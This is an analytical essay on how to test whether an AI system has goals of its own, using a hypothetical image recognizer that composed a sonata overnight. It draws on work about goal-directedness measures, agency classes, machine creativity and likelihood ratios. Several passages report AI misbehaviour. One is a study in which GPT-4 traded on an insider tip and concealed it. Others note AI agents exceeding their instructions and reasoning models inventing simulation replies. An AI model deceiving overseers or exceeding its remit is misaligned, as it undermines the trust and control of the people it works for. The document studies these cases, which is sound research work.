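*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes defining agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, a definition that an experimenter can apply. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so blocking the pipe isn't its goal. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

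Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It can choose to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90% and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

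and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter can then change the ice, the cheese or both.

| Chance of going the way it chose | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance of cheese if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% |

Someone who saw only the conditions in the top row couldn't tell a mouse that pursues cheese from one that always turns right. Moving the cheese would distinguish the two. A mouse that always heads for the side where the cheese is more likely to be would pass that test, but would choose wrongly on the slipperier ice. Only a mouse that accounts for both the ice and the cheese makes the better choice in all four rows. It also needs enough trials to detect what has changed before it can adapt.

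Another experiment tests whether the mouse seeks a position for its own sake or only as a means to get cheese. The experimenter makes the cheese arrive at random, regardless of where the mouse is. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it was seeking the position only to get cheese.

By this definition, a thermostat on its own isn't an agent. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reward the same way. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the finished system, with its parameters fixed, generally doesn't.

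A finished image recognizer therefore fails the test too. The recognizer together with its training would pass, because changing which labels counted as correct would produce a different network. But this larger system pursues correct labels. If the training also happened to produce a network that could make music, the music would be a side effect, like the rock's fit in the pipe.

Researchers could ignore how a system was created, as *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) does. It defines agency by whether one can consistently interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden world and the actions it takes there. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted as influencing that imagined world. Kenton and colleagues' definition suits the recognizer better, because the dispute is about whether the recognizer makes music to achieve some real effect.

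Kenton and colleagues prove that their method identifies agents correctly if, among other things, every agent always makes the best available choice. Real agents often don't, so the method could mistake an agent that fails to adapt for an object without goals, such as a rock.

### Measure how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, allow for clumsy agents by turning Dennett's idea into a number. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For a single decision, the formula is

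goal-directedness = average of [log P(choice | goal) − log(1 ÷ number of options)]

Here P(choice | goal) is the probability of the system's choice according to a model of somebody pursuing the goal. The model can have any level of skill, but its choices are otherwise as random as possible. The researchers use the level of skill that best predicts the real choices and add the results if there are several decisions.

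In their example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model does the same, so the average logarithm of its predictions is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that chose at random would score 0. A mouse that went away from the cheese 80% of the time would also score 0.19, because consistent avoidance is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent pursuit.

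MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. If no one can hear the recognizer's output, the recognizer scores zero for entertaining listeners. Reaching an easy goal is also weak evidence that a system pursues it. When the researchers enlarged the target area in a simulated grid in steps, the score of the best route to it fell each time, because more routes would have succeeded. Likewise, staying in key is no evidence of a goal if the decoder can only produce notes in that key.

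The measure can also mislead anyone who picks the goal after seeing the behaviour. A system that always responds to an input in the same way gets the maximum score for the goal of producing the outputs it produces. The recognizer would therefore get the maximum score for the goal of writing its own sonata. MacDermott and colleagues warn that measuring a language model against its own text would be similarly uninformative. The goal should concern something beyond the output, such as whether people hear music. Records of past nights aren't enough either, because investigators also need to try other behaviours in the same surroundings.

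### Separate the goal from the ability

A mouse with poor eyesight might want the cheese as much as any other and still score badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing a system's result with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result its abilities allow − random result)

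A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

One study tested language models in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, one measurement would typically be off by about 0.8 centimetres and the average of 16 by about 0.2, so a model trying to build the tallest tower should measure each block many times.

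To find out what each model could do, the researchers first asked it only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated 10,000 attempts by a builder that made the same errors but always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that, from a set of five blocks, two picked at random make a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the tallest two make one of 17.5. If model A measures well enough to reach 17 centimetres but builds only 16, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15), or 0.5. If model B also builds 16 centimetres, but its poorer measurements would allow no more than that, it scores 1 because it built as high as its ability allowed.

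The other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In one, the models only had to choose the arrangement. In another, they also had to build it, while a fifth of their actions went wrong and a fifth of the status updates contained an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all this with measuring. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task, with three, four and five blocks.

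Most of the models fell short of a full score, especially when they had to gather information. Many took too few measurements, although they had estimated heights fairly well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and given the margin of error, either may have reached it. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. The scores are weak evidence about current systems, because the researchers ran these tests in early 2025 and left out reasoning models, which often invented the simulation's replies.

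The correction depends on listing every relevant ability. A model might measure well and plan well but be bad at doing both together, which would look like a lack of effort. Everitt and colleagues report that the shortfall differs from the decline models show in long conversations, but some other missing skill could still explain it.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests ability first, then changes the agent's surroundings while keeping the task equally hard. The agent coped with those changes, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. Similarly, a recognizer might respond to a musical-looking detail in a picture without pursuing music.

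In Everitt and colleagues' tests, people told the models what to build. A high score therefore shows that a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal somebody gave it. The recognizer's staff want to know whether it has a goal that nobody gave it, which requires different experiments.

### What fixed networks lack, and what the law might require

Kagan and colleagues look for a condition that any agent must meet, whatever else agency requires. They sort systems by how they process information:

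Class I: output = gain × input + noise

Class II: output = T(input) + noise

Class III: output = Tₜ(input) + noise, where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, outputₜ)

A Class I system passes its input on, perhaps amplified or weakened. A Class II system applies a fixed rule, T, that can change the input into something quite different. In a Class III system, another rule, G, revises T after each output, so the system's own activity changes how it will respond next time. Kagan and colleagues argue that only Class III systems can be agents, but that being in this class isn't enough. One of their examples is a simulated electrical component that gradually adjusts its own sensitivity, but these adjustments only keep its activity near levels its designers set.

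A recognizer with fixed parameters applies the same rule to every picture, so it doesn't reach Class III, but the recognizer and its training program together would. As in Kenton and colleagues' test, the result depends on whether the training counts as part of the system.

The boundaries between the classes still need work. Kagan and colleagues put simple thermostats in Class I, where the output should reveal the input, apart from noise. But knowing that the heater is on doesn't tell us whether the room is at 12 degrees or 17, and they also list an on/off thermostat under Class II. The fixed recognizer falls short either way, but it would be unwise to settle a borderline case with this scheme alone.

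Fourie uses the word "agent" in a different sense, and sorts agents into eight types using three distinctions: moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human. Fourie calls three of the types conventional, including the corporation, which is a collective, legal, non-human agent. Three others are contested, including whole nations as moral agents. The remaining two, legal and moral agents that are individual and non-human, are controversial. A composing machine would belong with these if it were an agent at all.

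Legal agency is the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, as when a company signs a contract. A legislature could in principle give a machine that status without evidence that it has goals. Fourie thinks the legal question is more pressing because AI agents have recently exceeded their instructions. If someone calls the recognizer an agent, an investigator should first find out whether the claim is about law, moral responsibility or behaviour.

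### Four experiments on the recognizer

A plain recognizer can't learn that its outputs have new consequences unless a later picture shows them, so we already know it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test. The experiments are more useful for testing the whole system that composed overnight, which might also include a memory, a timer, a language model and links to other programs.

The investigator should first write down which of these parts count as the system and what goal they might be pursuing, such as getting people to hear music. She can then make four changes.

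| Change | Result that suggests a goal | Result that suggests a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|
| Block its usual route to music | It finds another route | It keeps sending scores to the disconnected decoder |
| Change what composing leads to | It changes its outputs so that people still hear music | It produces the same outputs, which now lead to noise |
| Remove the prompt | It composes with no instruction, timer or example to start it | It stops, or does whatever a new prompt suggests |
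| Interrupt it repeatedly | It tries again, changes its method and stops once it succeeds | It gives up at once or repeats the same steps indefinitely |

She could block the usual route by disconnecting the decoder and leaving a second one available that needs its labels in a different order. She should first check that the system can use the second decoder when someone asks it to. If it can't, its silence would show only that it lacks the ability, which is not evidence about its goals. If it does switch, a programmer may have written a rule to use the second decoder whenever the first one fails. That explanation would be less likely if the system also used several unfamiliar routes that no programmer could have planned for.

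To change the consequences, she could give the system two output channels and connect only one of them to a speaker. Each night she would toss a coin to pick the working channel and mark it with a coloured square in the input picture. Suppose the system chose the working channel on 16 of 20 nights. Random choices would do at least that well only 0.6% of the time. MacDermott and colleagues' measure would give 0.19 a night, or about 3.9 in total. This means that assuming the system has this goal predicts its choices about 47 times better than assuming it guesses.

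The system might still have learned only to match colours to channels. So she would next change what the colours meant and give the system time to learn the new meanings. If it adapted, she could connect both channels to the speaker. A system that pursued music should have no reason to prefer the channel the square indicated. The system might also have pursued music only because it brought staff into the room. To test this, she could let the music play but keep the staff away. If the system stopped composing once it had time to learn that nobody came, the music was probably a means of getting visits.

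If the system fails to adapt, even though it has the ability and enough time to learn, that is evidence that it isn't pursuing the goal she wrote down. It may still be pursuing another goal, since, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, a system can be strongly directed at something nobody thought to measure.

Removing the prompt means taking away every standing instruction, role description, example and timed job. The system must still have power and some input, so that it could compose but has no instruction to. Without them it would stop for the same reason a human composer would stop under anaesthetic. The experiment tests whether a system can decide that anything needs doing now, which Ferreira calls the activation problem in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026).

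Shkolnikov's work on deception shows why the prompt matters. In one well-known experiment, researchers had GPT-4 play an investment manager who received an insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then hid this, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov notes that changing the instructions from permissive to strongly discouraging greatly changed how often it made the trade. The researchers had supplied the role and its objective, and the model worked out what a person in that role might do. Shkolnikov's general conclusion is that "Emergent capability is not evidence of emergent provenance", meaning that a system can acquire a new ability while its objective still comes from people.

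If the system keeps composing without a prompt, the investigator should next examine its training. People might have rewarded it for filling silences, for instance. The habit would then have come from them, although it could still work as a goal in the finished system. Training a copy without those rewards would show whether the rewards caused the habit.

An investigator can easily count how often a system tries again, but the count is hard to interpret. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that collapsed when it reached a certain height, and each model could then start again or give up. But they warn that language models sometimes get stuck repeating an output, so a high count may not reflect effort toward a goal. Psychologists separate habits from goals by changing the value of the outcome, since a habit tends to continue when its outcome is no longer worth having.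 The investigator could do the same by playing the finished sonata throughout the building. A system whose only goal was for people to hear it should stop, while a timed job would start again at two the next morning.

She should run the same four experiments on a system she knows follows a fixed script. People who don't know which system is which should judge the results. If the scripted system also seems to pursue a goal, the experiments are too easy to pass.

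Passing one experiment would be weak evidence, because a backup rule, a learned association or a repeating loop can each produce behavior that looks goal-directed in one setting. If the system passed unfamiliar versions of all four experiments, we would have good reason to say it pursued music in both Dennett's sense and Kenton and colleagues' sense. It would still not be an agent by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde's standard unless its success or failure affected whether it continued to exist.

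The result could also be mixed. The system might find new routes to a goal and recover from interruptions while it has a prompt, then do nothing once the prompt is gone. That would show that it can skilfully pursue a goal somebody else supplied, which is what people want from an AI assistant.

If the behaviour does suggest a goal, Wong advises looking for an internal basis as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes one method using probes, which are simple programs that try to read goal-related information from a network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the system might not use it. So the investigator should also alter that activity, much as researchers steered GPT-4o by strengthening a single feature. If changing the internal record of which channel works made the system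 switch channels, she would know that it used the record to choose a channel.

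## Judge creativity separately from agency

The recognizer could fail every test for goals and still write a sonata that people call creative. Many people would find this odd because they assume that only an agent can create anything. Philosophers disagree about that assumption, and whether it is true affects what creative music could show about the machine that made it.

### Why composing seems to show more than sorting

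When a machine composes music, it seems to make choices of its own, because composing has no right answer and we are used to hearing music as an expression of somebody's feelings or taste. An image classifier that separates photographs of cats from photographs of bicycles doesn't give this impression, because people settled the right answers in advance.

A network that composes tunes can score possible next notes in the same way that a classifier scores labels. The tunes may vary because a program often picks among the high-scoring notes with some randomness, but this randomness doesn't give the network a purpose.

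One early computer composition was made largely by sorting acceptable notes from unacceptable ones. According to BBVA OpenMind, Lejaren Hiller and Leonard Isaacson produced the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet, in the 1950s by having a computer generate notes more or less at random and test them against rules of classical harmony and counterpoint. The program kept the notes that passed. If none did, it erased everything it had written so far and started again. Someone with a recognizer that could tell good phrases from bad could build a composer in much the same way.

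Sorting can also serve a purpose. *Exploration of the creative processes in animals, robots, and AI* (Sueur, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) describes how male bowerbirds build structures out of branches to attract females, and arrange pebbles, seeds and leaves at the entrance by size or from dark to light. A bowerbird sorting pebbles is more likely to be an agent than the computer that composed the *Illiac Suite*.

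### New, surprising and valuable

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creativity as the ability to produce ideas or objects that are new, surprising and valuable. In *The Creative Mind*, she distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to history. A child who discovers that a tune can work when played backwards has had an idea that is new to her, although composers have used it for centuries.

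A melody written by rolling dice is almost certainly new to history, because 48 possibilities for each of 64 notes give about 4 × 10¹⁰⁷ possible melodies. For the recognizer, "new to the maker" could mean that the melody was neither in its training data nor among its earlier outputs. An investigator could check this by searching both for copied passages.

*Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) explains how surprise differs from newness. A piece can be unlike anything in a reference collection and still be predictable from one bar to the next. Another can belong to a familiar style but repeatedly do something its listeners don't expect. The researchers propose separate calculations for value, newness and surprise, but they have not yet tested them against human judgements.

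Listeners may not clearly separate value, newness and surprise. Rossignol and colleagues cite a study in which 43 people judged unfinished pieces of music. Value and newness were enough to predict how creative a piece seemed, and the ratings for newness and surprise were statistically indistinguishable. Rossignol's group replies that newness and surprise are hard to tell apart when people rate unfinished music on a single overall scale. They may be right, but they accept that nobody has yet shown that their own measures differ in practice.

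Boden also described three ways of reaching a creative idea: combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing style, and transforming the style itself. The recognizer's tune could be an example of any of these, but each would need different evidence.

- **Combining:** The tune might join the rhythm of a waltz to the scale of a Bengali song. An investigator would need to find out where the two came together. If the decoder takes its rhythms from one table and its pitches from another, the programmer combined them.
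- **Exploring:** The tune might remain a waltz but move through an unusual series of keys. One such tune could be luck. Several that used different possibilities of the waltz would be better evidence that the system had learned the style.
- **Transforming:** Arnold Schoenberg did this when he stopped organizing his music around a home key. A recognizer whose decoder contains only the seven notes of a major key can't do anything similar, because every output becomes one of those notes. If it could change the decoder, a tune that broke the old rules might still be a fault. Later pieces that consistently followed a new rule would make a fault less likely.

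Boden's definition of creativity doesn't require a system to want anything. It would still apply to the result if the system combined ideas, or explored or even transformed a conceptual space, because of how people trained it.

### The case for requiring an agent

The philosopher Berys Gaut thinks a definition based only on such results is incomplete. *Creativity Reconsidered* quotes his example of someone who accidentally knocks over some paints in a studio, which spill onto a canvas and form a beautiful, original painting. The person wasn't creative, because the painting came about by luck. Gaut says that a tree with an elegant canopy isn't creative either, because it has no beliefs or desires and so doesn't act at all. He also thinks creativity involves understanding, skill and flair. According to the summary of his view in *Human Creativity and AI* (2025), AI can follow creative procedures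 but has trouble acting for a purpose.

Another argument, from Elliot Samuel Paul and Dustin Stokes, is that calling someone creative is a way of praising them, and that it makes no sense to praise someone for something they weren't responsible for. Their paper *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* describes an up-and-coming artist who makes striking images at the request of fans, then reveals that the artist is a computer program. The images look as good as before, but the reader may no longer want to call their maker creative.

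Sueur and colleagues compare a worm that crawls across paper, leaving a trail of paint, with a chimpanzee that paints with a brush. Both are authors if only the result matters, but the chimpanzee has a much better claim if authorship requires an intention to create. The worm would presumably crawl the same way without the paint. Some chimpanzees, however, keep drawing without food rewards, and in one experiment chimpanzees drew less on a touchscreen when their marks became invisible.

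That experiment resembles disconnecting the recognizer's speaker to see whether it stops composing. The chimpanzees stopped scribbling when their marks became invisible, which suggests that they were interested in the marks, though not that they intended to depict anything. The appearance of a painting can be much weaker evidence of purpose. Elephants in Thailand paint shapes that closely resemble elephants or bouquets, but researchers doubt that the elephants understand their pictures, because trainers taught them to make the shapes.

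### The case against requiring one

The psychologist Teresa Amabile takes the opposite view, that judges of creativity shouldn't need to know where a product came from. A product is creative if they find it new for its field and suitable for its task. By that standard the spilled painting could be creative, which sounds wrong only if we also have to call the clumsy visitor creative. *Extended Creativity* (Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1961 scheme that separates the creative person from the product, the process and the surroundings. With that distinction, someone could call the sonata creative without deciding whether the recognizer is.

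Some philosophers go further and say that a system can itself be creative without intending anything. Peter Langland-Hassan compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the notes harmonize because of the tuning, not by accident, even though the guitar intended nothing. He argues that training tunes a network in a similar way.

This is a good reply to Gaut's example. The spilled paint shows that an accident isn't creative, but a result can be neither accidental nor intended. Tuning may not be enough for creativity, though. *Creativity Reconsidered* objects that one pleasing result could be the first of many near-identical ones, so it requires an ability to keep producing new things.

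On this view, having an intention and adapting to obstacles are two kinds of evidence for the ability. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but we know that she planned *Wuthering Heights* and worked through many difficulties in writing it, so we can reasonably infer that she could have written another. To credit the recognizer with the ability to compose, we would need a similar record of how its sonata came about, or many more pieces.

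The paper is less convincing when it appeals to how people talk. Its charts show the phrase "creative AI" spreading in books and news, but the counts include uses where the writer is denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, as "creative software" usually does. Even if nearly everyone called AI creative, Gaut could still say they were overlooking something important.

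### Tool, collaborator or participant

People who agree about agency may still disagree about who made a particular work. In 2022 Jason Allen won a $300 first prize at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made with Midjourney, an image generator. He had spent hours on the prompt, chosen among the results, edited the picture and had it printed. Cross uses the case in *Tool, Collaborator, or Participant* to ask what people do when they make art with AI.

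Midjourney could be a tool, like a camera. But a photographer can know in principle what a filter will do, whereas Allen couldn't know exactly what picture a prompt would produce. That might make Midjourney more like a collaborator, such as a studio assistant who paints an artist's backgrounds. But we normally expect a collaborator to have some autonomy or creativity, and many philosophers deny that AI has either.

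Cross adds a third role, the participant. In 1974 the artist Marina Abramović laid out objects ranging from flowers to a gun and invited an audience to use them on her as they wished. The audience's behavior was the point of the work. Similarly, an artist can choose prompts to find out how an image generator represents the world, and the pictures then mainly record what happened. This kind of participation needn't involve agency, because an image generator normally runs when somebody gives it a prompt, whereas Abramović's audience could have refused to take part.

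A researcher who feeds pictures to the recognizer and listens to its decoded scores could describe it in any of these ways. But all three roles include a human artist, and the overnight scene has none. *Art-ificial* (Helliwell, 2022) gives a five-level scale of machine autonomy, and that scene would belong at the top. The scale runs from a tool that makes no unsupervised decisions to a machine that decides to make art in the first place, which no system did at the time.

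Helliwell argues that some AI systems already meet the requirements of Boden's account of creativity, and that they fail only the agency requirement of Gaut's. She then defends a minimal kind of agency that would let AI be creative on Gaut's account too. Other philosophers similarly require only that a system be directed at goals, not that it be conscious of them.

A minimal requirement for agency makes machine creativity easier to accept, but it also makes agency less remarkable. On Floridi and Sanders's account, for instance, a recognizer that kept learning could count as an agent before it composed any music.

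### Why the music cannot prove agency on either view

Even if Gaut is right that every creative maker is an agent, we can't infer agency from a piece of music without first knowing that it was creative in his sense. A tune that somebody wrote on purpose can be identical, note for note, to one that came from an accident, so we would have to establish agency by some other means to tell which it was. We would then no longer need the music to prove agency.

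If creativity doesn't require an agent, we can call the music creative based only on the result or the ability behind it, but we can't infer from this whether the system is an agent.

The argument from creativity to agency has two steps, and no single meaning of "creative" supports both. It is tempting because each step is reasonable on one meaning, and it is easy to switch meanings between them. Someone might call the sonata creative because it is new, surprising and valuable, which doesn't require an agent. They might then say that creative works need a creator with intentions, and conclude that the recognizer has intentions.

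People's judgements may encourage this mistake. *Creativity Reconsidered* cites a 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which found that people who attributed more agency to artificial systems also tended to attribute more creativity to them. The finding doesn't show which judgement came first, or whether either was correct.

The way a system works could still provide evidence of both. Suppose the recognizer's records showed that it had written several drafts, compared their endings and rewritten the one that didn't fit. That would suggest creative ability, and perhaps a goal. Someone who heard only the finished sonata wouldn't have that evidence.

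### Convincing music from Cope's program

David Cope's EMI fooled most of the music faculty with its imitation of Chopin, but people can describe how it worked. According to BBVA OpenMind, it compared at least two works by the same composer and looked for recurring patterns, which Cope called signatures. It used one of the composer's pieces as a guide to where each signature belonged in the new piece.

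To fill the gaps this left between the signatures, EMI counted features of the composer's music, such as repeated notes and the directions the voices moved, and built a statistical model from the counts. It then wrote passages that followed the model and adjusted them to join the signatures smoothly. Cope used the method to imitate Bach, Mozart, Debussy, Bartók and others, as well as himself.

EMI's pieces were new and, for many listeners, valuable. They are good examples of combination, and arguably of exploration, since EMI produced new pieces within a composer's style. Transformation would have defeated its purpose, because an imitation of Chopin has to sound like Chopin. None of the steps requires a wish to compose or an opinion about the result. Because EMI was built for music, we can't infer from it how well a more general-purpose system could compose.

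### Tunes from general language models

Language models are a better comparison. They can write music in ABC notation, which uses letters for notes and ordinary characters for rhythm and key. In early tests, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could write valid tunes this way but struggled with harmony. By 2026, researchers were comparing their own systems with language models that composed this way. *Text2Score* (2026), for instance, compared its system with one in which GPT-5.1 composed in ABC notation without any fine-tuning on music.

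A tune in ABC notation is hardly a new kind of output for a language model. It is text, which the model writes one token at a time, as it would write a recipe. People also post such tunes online, so the training data may well have included some.

Kader, Sazzad and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation*, tested nine language models on two traditions of Bengali song, those of Rabindranath Tagore and Kazi Nazrul Islam. They gave the models lyrics and musical instructions and asked for melodies in ABC notation. Three people who knew both traditions and had formal training in music theory rated 20 melodies from each model. The table shows the scores, out of 5, for four of the models.

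| Model | Structure | Emotion | Harmoniousness | Right genre | Right style |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.65 | 3.42 | 3.53 | 95% | 40% |
| Cogito v1 preview, 8 billion parameters | 3.30 | 3.00 | 3.35 | 65% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 2.96 | 2.18 | 2.77 | 75% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1.95 | 1.35 | 2.05 | 0% | 0% |

A melody had the "right genre" if most raters recognized it as South Asian classical music, and the "right style" if most matched it to the composer the researchers had requested. Gemini got the genre right in 19 of its 20 melodies but the style in only eight. With so few melodies, its true rate for style could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

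The scores also don't show how far the models were from human composers, because the raters heard no human melodies. The raters agreed only moderately about structure and harmoniousness, and less about emotion. ABC notation can't express some of these traditions' slides and ornaments, which may have made the styles harder to recognize. Stronger models have also come out since.

The Qwen model in the table kept to the requested scale at least 99% of the time, but none of its 20 rated melodies was in the right style. Staying in key is therefore very weak evidence that the recognizer, or any other system, has learned a musical tradition, even when no decoder is restricting the notes.

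*MusiChat* (2026) reports a test in which 35 listeners heard three melodies for each set of lyrics, one from a fixed procedure and two from methods that used a language model, without being told how the melodies had been made. The 18 listeners with some musical training rated the fixed procedure most natural on average, at 3.26. The nine without training rated one of the language-model methods highest, at 3.90, and the eight most experienced rated the other highest, at 3.46. These groups are too small to show which method sounds most natural, but if listeners can't agree on whether a fixed procedure or a language model sounds more natural, they can't infer much from naturalness about what produced a tune.

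### AlphaGo's move 37

The best-known surprising move by a machine came from AlphaGo, which only ever played Go, the task people had trained it for. Move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol led expert players to reconsider their strategies. AlphaGo's developers at DeepMind reported that the program had calculated a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing that move.

That number is less impressive than it sounds. After 36 moves, a Go board has about 325 empty points. Suppose a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing each of 250 of them. The player would then choose one of those 250 points 2.5% of the time, or about once in 40 moves, while a player who picked points at random would do so 77% of the time. Move 37 was remarkable because it was good as well as unlikely.

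The move fits Boden's definition well, since it was new to most players, surprising and valuable. It is also a clear case of exploration, because AlphaGo found a possibility that the rules of Go had always allowed. Whether it was creative in Gaut's sense depends on whether AlphaGo was an agent, and we can't tell that from the move.

AlphaGo's training explains why it would play such a move. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved the system by having it play against itself. They chose winning as its goal, and during a game it searched ahead for moves likely to achieve that. A move could therefore score well even if few people would have considered it.

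The recognizer's sonata is harder to explain this way, because composing a sonata doesn't help a network label pictures correctly, whereas an unusual move can help win a game of Go.

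## Weigh the findings for an image recognizer that composes

These checks will give an investigator several findings, some much stronger than others. She can combine them by updating the odds of agency in the same way as for surprise, multiplying the odds by each finding's likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more probable the finding is if the system is an agent than if it isn't. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of agency, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

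### From a finding to a probability

Suppose that of 10,000 systems that might have goals of their own, 100, or 1%, really do. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Finding | Agents that show it | Non-agents that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a system showing it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports a sudden jump in ability | 30 of 100 | 1,980 of 9,900 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
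| The jump survives every check | 6 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 3 | 2.9% |
| Experiments show that the system pursues a goal | 50 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 50 | 34% |

A reported jump is weak evidence of agency because many systems that aren't agents also show one when the scoring, harness or prompt changes. The checks remove most of these false alarms, but they don't rule out real jumps in systems without goals, such as the network that learned to add modulo 113. The likelihood ratio of 3 is based on the assumption that agents produce unexplained jumps somewhat more often, perhaps because they can seek out tools or practice that nobody gave them. An investigator who doubts this could use a ratio of 1, in which case the jump would not be evidence of agency.

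Each row of the table starts from the same 1%. Multiplying the last two ratios gives 150, which would raise the probability to 60%, but this is valid only if the two findings are independent both among agents and among non-agents. If a script that nobody had found made a system play music and also reconnect a broken decoder, it would produce both findings, and multiplying the ratios would count the same evidence twice.

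### What could justify a ratio of 50

The ratio for the goal experiments depends heavily on what share of non-agents pass them. If 5% pass instead of 1%, the ratio falls to 10 and the probability of agency falls to 9%. If only 0.1% pass, the ratio is 500 and the probability is about 83%.

The investigator can estimate how often scripted systems pass by testing the scripted controls, but only if she tests a lot of them. If none of 300 passes, she can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%.

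Finding out how many agents would pass is harder, because nobody has an agreed collection of machine agents to test. People or animals could stand in for them, but *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) warns that a ratio measured on humans may not apply to very different systems. The paper is about consciousness, but the warning applies to agency too. It adds that a test a system can't take should have a ratio of 1. A plain recognizer can only output label scores, so if it gives no reason for composing, it hasn't failed a test of its reasons.

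In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg calculated ratios from behaviour alone. In their simulation, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four balloons. A "device" bases each move on its last move and what is directly in front of it. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. A program calculates how probable the triangle's whole path is under each description.

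The path favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1 when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and "device" by more than 200 million to 1 when it ran in circles. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. This path favoured "device" by about a trillion to 1 if agents could never change goals, but "agent" by about 700 trillion to 1 once the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

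Even an enormous ratio can depend on which possibilities the investigator included. For the composing system, the list of non-agents has to include timers, backup rules and repeating loops, because an investigator who leaves them out will conclude too easily that the system is an agent.

Ratios can also come from expert judgement. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) used 206 indicators to assess the evidence that various systems are conscious. They assigned basic ratios of 1.5 to weak support, 3 to moderate, 8 to strong and 50 to overwhelming. When they combined all their evidence, the ratio was about 28 for humans, 4.6 for chickens, 0.43 for language models from 2024, and 0.05 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. By that standard, a ratio of 50 is a lot to claim for one set of experiments on a composing machine. But these values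 are also choices, and when Shiller and colleagues used fewer categories of strength, the results were much more moderate for the systems with the largest changes in probability.

### What the numbers mean while agency is disputed

Philosophers disagree about what agency is, so a critic could fairly object that a 34% chance of agency means nothing without a definition. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) offers a working definition that requires only perception, action and goal-directedness, and calls it very weak. Under so loose a definition, a starting probability of 1% would be too low for many machines.

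An investigator can answer the critic by doing a separate calculation for each definition. If an agent is a system that adapts its behaviour to reach a goal, the experiments might have a ratio of 50, and the result would be 34%. If an agent must also depend on its own success to keep existing, as Barandiaran and his co-authors require, the ratio might be close to 1 and the result would be 1%. Someone who finds the definitions equally plausible could average the results and report about 17%, but that would hide the gap between them.

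Chandaria and colleagues found the same difficulty with consciousness. Their assessments of current language models ranged from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how they read the evidence and which theories they favoured. They say this spread shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and that it shouldn't be taken as an established range.

The result also depends on the starting probability. With a ratio of 50, a start of 0.1% leads to about 5%, and a start of 10% leads to about 85%. For this reason, Shiller and colleagues decline to endorse their own final probabilities, but they tentatively endorse comparisons between systems. The illustrative figures here should be read the same way. They can't establish that a machine has a 34% chance of being an agent, but they do show that a successful experiment on its goals should change our minds much more than a surprising tune.

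### One surprise among 204 tasks

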